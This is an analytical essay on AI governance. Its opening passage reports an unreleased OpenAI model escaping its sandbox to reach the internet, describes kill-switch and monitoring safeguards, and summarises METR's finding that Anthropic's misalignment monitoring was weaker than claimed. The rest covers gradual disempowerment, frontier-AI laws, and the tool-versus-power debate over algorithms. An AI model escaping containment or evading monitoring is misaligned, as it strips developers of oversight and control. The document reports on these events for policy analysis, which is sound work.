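Recent events at OpenAI bear on whether developers can reliably restrict access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some training in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported at the time that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run models they don't yet trust. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks.

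From what OpenAI has made public, the September case does not appear to be a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because the company could stop its models and resumed work within two weeks. But its containment had failed for the second time in a few months. The pauses are evidence that a leading company will stop valuable work, at least briefly, when containment fails.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

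The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so the total delay also includes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. An agent taking two actions a second would take 70 in those 35 seconds, but 7,200 if nobody noticed the problem for an hour. Detection therefore matters more than the speed of the switch. This account of the safeguards comes from the company, and outsiders have not published a test of them.

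OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organized argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

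In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report. *Misalignment* is a tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

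An assurance that AI is safe because its capabilities are limited stops holding as those capabilities grow. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought that agents lost track of long tasks too easily to operate alone for extended periods. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the mostly software-related tasks that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. Completing long software tasks is different from undermining human control, but planning and persistence help with both, so a judgement about July's models may not hold for models available next summer.

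### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its power permanently even if no AI system tries to seize it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
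3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so lost influence in one can spread to the others.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because companies need workers. States also depend on people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies with today's oil states, which can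 often ignore their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them.

Competition drives the third step, even if nobody wants the overall result. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals.

People might grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If an economy grew from 100 to 1,000 while people's income rose from 60 to 100, they could buy more than before, but their share would have fallen from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. Disempowerment becomes *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving people unable to afford necessities.

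The obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The fifth step is that this would replace lost wages but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

The comparison with oil states is helpful but incomplete. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, so strong institutions can survive when a government gains income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. Pensioners also keep considerable political influence after they stop working. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both examples come from societies that still need most of their adults to work. There is no example of a society that doesn't, so the third step is hard to test in advance.

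*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or an electricity shortage could slow the replacement of human workers. An interruption could also make matters worse if people had already lost the skills they needed to take over, as in the power-grid example. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain from widespread AI use to lost jobs and unaffordable necessities. It concludes that much of the management of this risk would have to happen outside the AI companies, for example by ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

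### The reply that institutions change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the speed will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed a great deal without acting as an independent species.

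They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A manager's work is mostly open-ended, so if the gap persists, companies will need people for longer than one would expect from AI's scores in mathematics and programming.

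The position of Kapoor and colleagues implies an answer to Kulveit's paper, though they are not replying to it specifically. If institutions change slowly, people have time to notice that they are losing influence and respond. This is a good reply to predictions of sudden change, but a weaker one to an argument about gradual change, which could take 50 years and still be irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues rely on constraints such as regulators and professional norms to slow change, but these are also forms of human participation, which Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether those constraints will last.

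Several observations would help to decide between them:

| What to observe | Would support gradual disempowerment | Would support the view that institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | It falls for many years as AI use spreads | It recovers as people move into new work |
| Major company decisions | Firms that require human approval lose business | Firms that require human approval compete well |
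| Open-ended tasks | AI catches up and companies stop using people | The gap persists, or people remain necessary anyway |
| Politics | Governments that need less income tax become less responsive to voters | Voters win reforms that protect their income and influence |

The evidence so far is mixed. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is narrower than the one behind Kulveit and colleagues' 60% figure because it leaves out the self-employed, and it can fall for reasons other than AI. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. Other studies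 found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers' employment held steady or grew.

Part of the disagreement doesn't affect what to do now. Kapoor and colleagues say the most neglected defence against AI risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A power company that keeps its planners in practice would be safer whichever view is right.

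### What frontier-AI rules add

Ordinary laws on algorithms usually regulate particular uses, such as scoring a borrower or ranking a feed. Rules on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, apply to the developer however customers use the model, and they can cover risks that arise before release. Covering that period matters because both of OpenAI's pauses concerned models that the public could not yet use.

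| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | Law in force since January 2026 | Law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |

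The EU code requires developers to assess four risks for every model it covers: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Developers must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. They must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, the shortest of the code's reporting deadlines. The underlying duties in the EU AI Act have applied since August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information or order a recall.

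Few companies have these duties. In a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed 5 to 15 would. They warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models, and that the AI Office needed many more staff.

The American laws rely more on public disclosure. California also protects whistleblowers. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Publishing a framework lets outsiders hold a company to its promises, but METR's review of Anthropic suggests that public documents can make safeguards look stronger than they are. An auditor who sees the unpublished evidence can correct that impression. Illinois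 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Incident-reporting rules can also miss useful warnings. California treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model that reached the internet and did no damage might go unreported. The EU code is better here because a near miss can require a developer to update its report on the model.

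Frontier rules are weakest against the kind of failure in the power-grid example. Under the EU code, developers should consider how many users a model has, how it interacts with other AI systems and whether one failure could set off others. But a developer can't make thirty power companies keep their planners in practice or buy different models. An energy regulator could do both by requiring each company to run its network without the model one day a year and by limiting how many neighbouring companies may depend on the same model.

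## Are algorithms tools or sources of power?

A regulator can order a power company to keep its planners because the company is easy to find and able to obey. It is harder to know whom a regulator should address when a score or ranking controls people and nobody seems to have given an order. On the *tool view*, algorithms only carry out human purposes, so responsibility and regulation should fall on the people who use them. On the *power view*, algorithms, or those who run them, hold a distinct power over others that somebody has to justify and limit. The dispute affects who pays for harm, what people can demand before a decision takes effect, and when control over a market becomes unlawful.

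### What counts as power

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the possibility of imposing one's will on the conduct of others. The legal scholars Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026) use this definition in *数字权力的“第三领域”属性* ("The 'third realm' attribute of digital power") because it doesn't require power to come from the state or the law. A medieval guild, the head of a family or a monopolist can have power in this sense.

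Weber's definition of power requires a will. A police officer who orders a driver to stop has power over the driver in this sense. But when a location error kept a person's health code red and sent them into quarantine, nobody's will prevailed, because nobody wanted that result.

The philosopher Seth Lazar uses a wider sense of power in *Power and AI* (2022), in which people have power over others if they can significantly affect their interests, their options, or their beliefs and desires. A courier who gets fewer orders after refusing some is under the platform's power in this sense, even if no manager knows who she is. Lazar thinks such power needs justifying in three respects: its purpose, how its holder exercises it, and the holder's right to have it. A fraud detector might serve a good purpose and still fail on the other two, for example if people get no reasons for its decisions and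 nobody authorized the company that runs it.

The wider sense can cover too much, since even a baker who stops selling rye bread changes people's options. It therefore matters how much is at stake and how easily people can escape. Qiu Yaokun (2023), in *The Evasion of Algorithm and Its Regulation*, describes three ways of escaping an algorithm's control: staying out of its reach, adjusting one's behaviour to meet its requirements, and feeding it confusing signals. Because most people do none of these, Qiu considers algorithmic power effective overall, though he thinks a little evasion usefully limits it. A shopper can avoid a personalised price by logging out, but someone with a red health code had no comparable way to avoid its restrictions.

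### The tool view, premise by premise

The argument for the tool view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An algorithm has no purposes of its own. Zhang Min and Li Qian (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Security risks and legal control of AI applications"), accept that AI can make some decisions independently, but only within what people have set for it. It has no free will.
2. People choose to build and use it, and they profit from it.
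3. When software seems to coerce somebody, real people do the coercing. Hao attributes this point to a 2022 article by Dou Xiaodong and Ouyang Enqian.
4. Only people and their organizations can pay damages, serve a sentence or change their conduct because of a rule.
5. The law should therefore address people.

Zhang Min and Li Qian consider whether AI should become a legal person, able to hold rights and duties as a company does. Some Chinese scholars had proposed making AI an "electronic person" or giving it a limited form of legal personality. Zhang Min and Li Qian agree with the jurist Zheng Ge, who calls this unnecessary because people will have to answer for the harm anyway. It could also be dangerous, because a company might use an "electronic person" with no money to avoid compensating the people its software injures.

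The tool view is compatible with regulation. Zhang Min and Li Qian would freely allow most uses of AI, require permits for machines with emotions or self-awareness, and ban autonomous weapons. Their position also rules out the common excuse that the algorithm made the decision. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, officials chose to treat averaged income as evidence of debt.

The second premise is the weakest. The owner of a petrol station chooses to buy pricing software, but may not choose or even know of the strategy the software learns for punishing a rival's price cut. Zhang Min and Li Qian noticed a similar gap in 2018, when they feared that nobody would be liable for the death of the pedestrian hit by Uber's test car, because the driver was not driving and the software could not be sued. But the law held the driver responsible, and Uber settled with members of the victim's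 family.

If an algorithm is a tool, a person is responsible for using it, but it may also give that person power. Some who argue that algorithms are neutral compare them to a gun in the hands of a public authority, which can use it well or badly. But a gun also gives its owner power over people who don't have one.

### Winner and Lessig on rules built into technology

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued against the idea that technology is neutral in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Zhang Haizhu applies Winner's two senses of "politics" to algorithms in *Publicity of Algorithms and Its Realization in Algorithmic Governance* (2023).

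A design can be political in the sense that it serves somebody's political aim. Winner's example was the bridges over Long Island's parkways. He said the planner Robert Moses had built them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from a public beach. Other scholars have disputed the story, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway, but the idea does not depend on it. A programmer who deliberately includes ethnicity in a credit score is also building a political aim into a design.

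In the other sense, a technology favours certain political arrangements whatever its users intend. Winner thought nuclear power encouraged authoritarian management, while scattered solar panels suited a democracy better. Zhang Haizhu finds three such traits in machine learning: it depends on data, it relies on correlations rather than causes, and it is partly autonomous. His example is software that directs police patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but old records lead the software to send 60% of patrols to one of them. If every patrol makes the same number of arrests, that district will supply 60% of the arrests, and the new data will seem to confirm the old allocation, even if no one intends that result.

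Zhang Haizhu's own remedy complicates this stronger claim. He wants officials, social scientists and the public to help design the software, because algorithms are malleable. If a better design would remove a trait, the trait is partly a choice, and a defender of the tool view can attribute it to the designers. Random patrols, for example, would give the police model fairer data. Winner's argument still matters for timing, because many choices are hard to reverse once an agency has organized its work around a system. In a related article, *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang Haizhu and Li Zhixin call for bringing such systems back under political control.

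The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a different argument with the slogan "code is law". He identified four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which in cyberspace means code. A law against entering a building relies on the threat of punishment, so a person can break it and then argue in court that it is unjust. If the door opens only for approved faces, a person who is shut out can't break the rule first and contest it afterwards. Code can therefore enforce a rule that no legislature has passed and no judge has examined.

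The slogan "code is law" is a metaphor, as Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun acknowledge. Code doesn't create a duty to obey, and a court can order a company to change it. Unlike law, code also needs no public procedure, which is a good reason to examine who writes it.

### Is the algorithm itself power?

Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun gave the boldest version of the power view in 2021, writing that the algorithm *is* power because of the control it exerts. Their view has some merit, since millions of people follow a navigation app or read what a feed shows them, often without knowing which company wrote the software or what the company wanted. On this account, asking about the owner's intentions misses most of the algorithm's influence.

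Hao objects on practical grounds that if the algorithm is power, it is unclear whether a law should regulate the algorithm, the power or a third thing called algorithmic power. A regulator might, for example, demand a change to the code that calculates a credit score when the real problem is that every bank refuses applicants with a low score.

The same example suggests a deeper objection. A score affects people only while banks rely on it, and it loses that influence if they stop, even though the code stays the same. In a review of research on algorithmic power in management, Bao, Ma and colleagues (2024) note that scholars such as Daniel Neyland and Norma Möllers deny that algorithms have any power in themselves. That seems right. The influence is real, but it comes from software, institutions and habits working together, and the algorithm is only one part of that arrangement.

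### Power that belongs to a platform or a state

A more moderate version attributes the power to whoever runs the system. According to Hao, Yu Miao equates algorithmic power with the power of platforms. Chen Canqi (2023) develops this idea in *Legal Regulation of the Abuse of Algorithmic Power by Platforms*, describing the algorithm as the platform's "agent". In her account, the platform's power comes from its technical lead, its data and users, and its capital. These sources reinforce each other. Uber, for example, uses passenger data to estimate what passengers will pay and passenger ratings to discipline drivers. The resulting profits can pay for better software.

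Other writers give different accounts of who holds algorithmic power. *Unveiling Algorithmic Power and Its Abstract Domination in the Digital Intelligence Era* describes capital as using algorithms to dominate people who believe they are choosing freely. Zhang Aijun and Sun Yuxun (2021), in *算法权力及其国家能力形塑的主体透视* ("Algorithmic power and the actors who shape state capacity"), describe the state and capital as competing to control society through algorithms, while the public is mostly passive. The law professor Zhang Linghan emphasizes how far public and private algorithmic power have become intertwined. This account fits cases such as a city that buys its welfare software from a company, where an analysis that attributed algorithmic power only to platforms would leave out the city.

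The best objection is that some influence cannot be attributed to any single person or organization. When ten employers use the same hiring model, an applicant it rejects is shut out of all ten, just as if they had agreed to blacklist her, yet no single organization imposed this outcome. The model's supplier may not even know that all ten use it.

A defender can reply that the supplier still has power in Lazar's wider sense, because it could change her options by changing the model. This reply is good when there is one supplier, but weaker when ten suppliers' models share a flaw because they were trained on similar data.

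### Digital power as a third form

Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. They argue that digital power is neither public nor private, and that forcing it into either category reduces it to ordinary power with better equipment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Public and private power both have identifiable holders, such as a ministry or a company, whom the law can limit.
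2. Digital control often arises from the continuous operation of data, code and technical rules, without a command from anyone.
3. Forms of power have always matched the social space in which people lived. Early communities had traditional authority, and modern states, which separated public from private life, had public power.
4. Digital technology has created a "third realm" in which public and private life merge, so it has its own form of power.

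They borrow the term "third realm" from the historian Philip Huang, who used it for the middle ground between village mediation and the formal courts in Qing dynasty China. They therefore call digital power an "intermediate power" and want "intermediate rights" and "intermediate duties" to balance it.

One of their examples is a housing estate whose face-recognition gate locks out a resident who has not paid the management fee, without anyone issuing an order or a legal document. They conclude that the power belongs to the technical system rather than to the government or the management company.

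The example supports the tool view at least as well. The gate locks out debtors only because somebody connected it to the accounts and decided that debtors may not enter. The management company benefits, and it could disconnect the two systems in an afternoon. Describing the lockout as the system's act would give the company the excuse that the tool view is meant to prevent. The historical argument is also doubtful, because a match between past societies and their forms of power does not prove that a new technology must produce a new form.

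The theory is stronger where public and private roles actually merge. A commercial credit score can determine whether a person can rent a flat, and a government may rely on a platform's data to enforce its rules. In such cases the limits on public authorities don't apply to the platform, and the authority can shift responsibility to it. Duties that apply to both would prevent them from avoiding accountability in this way.

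Wang Yuan asked in the title of a 2025 article whether digital power is a legal concept. A legal concept normally has consequences. If an official's act is an exercise of public power, for instance, it needs legal authority, and a citizen can challenge it if that authority is missing. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun admit that "intermediate power" is a descriptive term that does not yet directly affect particular rights or duties. Lawmakers can use the term to identify a problem, but judges can't use it to decide cases until a statute or a court attaches consequences to it.

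### The red codes in Henan

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. Some depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. On June 13, people reported online that depositors' health codes had turned red. Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) reconstruct the case in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("How the public perceives algorithmic risk in automated administrative discretion").

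On June 22 the city announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code at a location in Zhengzhou. The other 871, about two-thirds, were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. Disciplinary inspectors found that officials in the city's epidemic command had ordered the red codes without authority, and punished five people.

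Much of this supports the tool view. People overrode the software for a purpose unrelated to disease, and the city identified them within nine days. The software had not miscalculated anyone's risk of infection. The case is poor evidence that the algorithm itself is power, because the officials achieved their aim by ignoring its calculation. It also fits badly with the idea of a digital power that needs no commands.

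But the officials could hardly have done the same thing without the code. To stop 1,317 people by hand, they would have had to find each one and send someone with an order. Assuming two hours per person, that would have taken 2,634 hours, or about 330 eight-hour days. They would also have needed other cities' help to reach the 871 depositors who were elsewhere, and they would have had to state a reason in each written order. The red codes came without a reason, and some depositors at first thought they had crossed paths with an infected person.

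Liang Xin and Liu Tianying explain that this ability came from local governments, which made a green code a condition for travelling and returning to work, and from citizens, who gave up some of their privacy. A program that only calculated and displayed a colour would have affected nobody. The officials could use a system that guards, shops and stations all over the country already obeyed. It was a tool, and it gave them a practical power they would otherwise have lacked, although they never had the legal right to use it in this way. This best fits the version of the power view that assigns power to the operator, but naming "the state" as the owner is not precise enough to assign blame, because the individuals who exercised the power were not its rightful holders.

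On July 8, depositors in Shandong and Liaoning reported red codes again. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed a technical problem during a system upgrade and said it had fixed the codes by eight that evening. If that was true, this was a reliability failure in which nobody imposed their will on anyone; otherwise, officials had repeated the abuse. The effect on the depositors was the same either way, and they could not tell which had happened. An independent inspector with access to a record of every change to a code would have been able to find out.

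Liang Xin and Liu Tianying also analysed 9,328 posts and comments about health codes on the social network Weibo. Posts by legal and other experts were positive on average. Liang and Liu interpret this as a sign that experts blamed the individuals who misused the system rather than automated decisions themselves. This is weak evidence, since there were only 49 expert posts and a sentiment score does not measure whom a writer blames.

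### "Neutral tools" in American courts

American judges have faced a version of this dispute for almost two decades, because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled that a flat-sharing site could lose this protection because it had helped to create the allegedly discriminatory content by requiring users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The site would have stayed protected if it had only provided "neutral tools", such as an ordinary search function.

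Courts later applied the idea to recommendations. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned a man who died after buying fentanyl-laced heroin from someone he had met through a website. The same appeals court held that his mother could not sue over the site's recommendations and notifications because they were neutral tools that helped users communicate.

When Zhang Min and Li Qian call AI a tool, they place responsibility on the company that uses it, whereas the court in *Dyroff* used the word to place responsibility on the users who posted. A recommender system can be a tool for both, since users can find a hobby group through it while the company uses it to keep them on the site. Calling it a tool therefore can't settle who is liable until a court has decided whose tool it is and for what purpose.

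The Supreme Court complicated the argument in July 2024 with *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The court sent both cases back for more analysis, but the majority also said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

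A month later, another appeals court used that reasoning against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after trying a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. The judges in *Anderson v. TikTok* reasoned that if a platform's selection is its own expression, then a recommendation is the platform's own speech, and Section 230 covers only other people's speech. They let part of her mother's lawsuit go ahead, but suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

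*Anderson* is appealing because it prevents a company from describing its feed as its own speech when a state regulates it and as a neutral tool when a parent sues. But its reasoning is incomplete, because newspapers also express themselves by choosing which letters to print, and Section 230 arguably exists to protect a publisher's choices about other people's words. If every such choice removed that protection, little of it would remain.

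Other courts have taken that side. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalize the killer. A federal appeals court dismissed her case, reasoning that arranging and sorting content is part of publishing. In July 2025, a New York appeals court ruled three to two for the platforms in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case with similar claims about a racist massacre in Buffalo. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects the platforms if the feed is other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects them if the feed is their own speech.

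That result is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would leave no one answerable for a dangerous design just because the design carries speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided in September 2025, the court took a more careful approach. It mostly refused to block a Californian law that restricts addictive feeds for children, partly because whether a feed expresses anything depends on how its algorithm works. A feed that follows an editor's standards would have a stronger claim to protection than one that shows whatever keeps a child watching. This approach makes cases slower and more expensive, but it lets courts judge a system by what it does rather than by what it is called.

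### What each view implies for the three categories of risk

The table compares the three most usable positions. Treating the algorithm itself as power would add tests and inspections of code to every row without identifying who has to carry them out.

| | Tool view | Power of the operator | Digital power as a third form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: who is liable? | The people who made the system or used it carelessly | The same people, and the operator must also justify the risk it imposes | Whoever runs the system, with the same duties for agencies and companies |
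| Human decisional control: what process is due? | Whatever existing law requires of officials and companies | Notice, reasons and an appeal from any operator that people can't avoid | "Intermediate rights" against agencies and platforms alike |
| Social-level effects: what should competition policy address? | Agreements and decisions by people | The conduct of dominant platforms | The rules built into a system, even if no one firm dominates |

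The choice between seeing algorithms as tools and seeing them as sources of power matters least for reliability. If a driverless car enters a closed work zone and injures a worker, product liability law already deals with compensation. The power view would also require a company that exposes road workers to a known risk to explain, before anyone is hurt, why it may do so, even to people who never agreed to ride in its cars.

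The views differ most on due process, the right to a fair procedure. A Chinese official who fines a driver must normally give reasons and listen to a defence, even if software was involved in the decision. A platform that suspends a courier may owe her only what the contract and labour law provide. On the tool view, this difference is consistent because an employer was always free to act within the contract. On the power view, it is a mistake if the courier can't find similar work elsewhere, because losing the account may hurt her more than a fine would.

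Hao combines elements of both views when a government uses a company's software. The government should remain the only legal decision-maker, so that it can't blame its supplier. The company should answer to the government under their contract, and should also protect the data and inform the people affected. In the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, this would have kept the tax authority fully responsible for its accusations, whoever had written the model.

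In competition policy, the tool view leads investigators to look for an agreement or a deliberate abuse. Chen would go further and place special duties on "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses can't avoid, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does. She would also let regulators judge a platform's dominance by its active users, the share of their time it takes up and how much they depend on it, as well as by its sales. Her main example is the EU's €2.42 billion fine on Google in 2017 for demoting rival shopping services in its search results while favouring its own. The EU won that case under ordinary competition law, which suggests that a court can limit a platform's power without a theory of algorithmic power.

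Neither approach works well for two small petrol stations whose programs learn to keep prices high, because the stations have no agreement and neither is dominant. Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun propose looking at the rules built into the system, which would at least direct attention to the right place, but a regulator would still have to order someone to change the software.

### Can the views be combined?

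The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different questions: who should answer for what an algorithm does (the tool view), and how much control it gives some people over others and what those people owe in return (the power view). Yang Jian (2022) accepts parts of both in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构* ("Taking the social structure of personal information protection seriously"). He describes AI as a social tool but argues that it has changed who dominates whom in a democracy, so technology companies and governments have to earn the public's trust again. Ding (2022), in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, similarly treats algorithms as a way for people and machines to make decisions together, and denies that algorithms are neutral.

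Legislators have often treated algorithms as both tools and sources of power without saying so. China's e-commerce and consumer laws place duties on companies, as do its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The commentary translated by CSIS describes the e-commerce and consumer laws as early responses to unfair pricing and opaque algorithms. But the duties are heavier for services that can influence public opinion, which is consistent with a concern about power as well.

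Hao proposes a more systematic combination that would regulate three relationships together: between the state and platforms, platforms and individuals, and the state and individuals. Each needs different rules. Individuals need explanations and a right to refuse automated decisions, platforms need limits on the data they collect, and the state needs outside supervision. Hao also suggests that platforms could help supervise the state, since they often know how officials use data. That would be risky where a platform depends on the same government for its licence or contracts.

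A workable rule would hold people responsible in every case and increase their duties with the power the system gives them. That power depends on how much the system can do to a person, how easily that person can avoid it, and whether the operator could have done the same without it. A café that uses software to plan its shifts would owe its staff little more than ordinary labour law requires. An authority that can confine people by changing a colour on their phones would need a legal basis for each change, a record of who made it and a fast appeal process.

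The rule leaves one disagreement, over harm that nobody chose or could easily have foreseen. Supporters of the tool view may regard it as bad luck, while Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun regard it as power without a holder. The law can sometimes avoid the question by deciding in advance who is responsible. In England, for example, a car's registered keeper normally has to pay a council's parking penalty, whoever parked the car. A competition law could likewise make a firm answerable for the prices its software sets once a regulator has warned it that the software punishes price cuts, because keeping the software unchanged would then be the firm's own decision.
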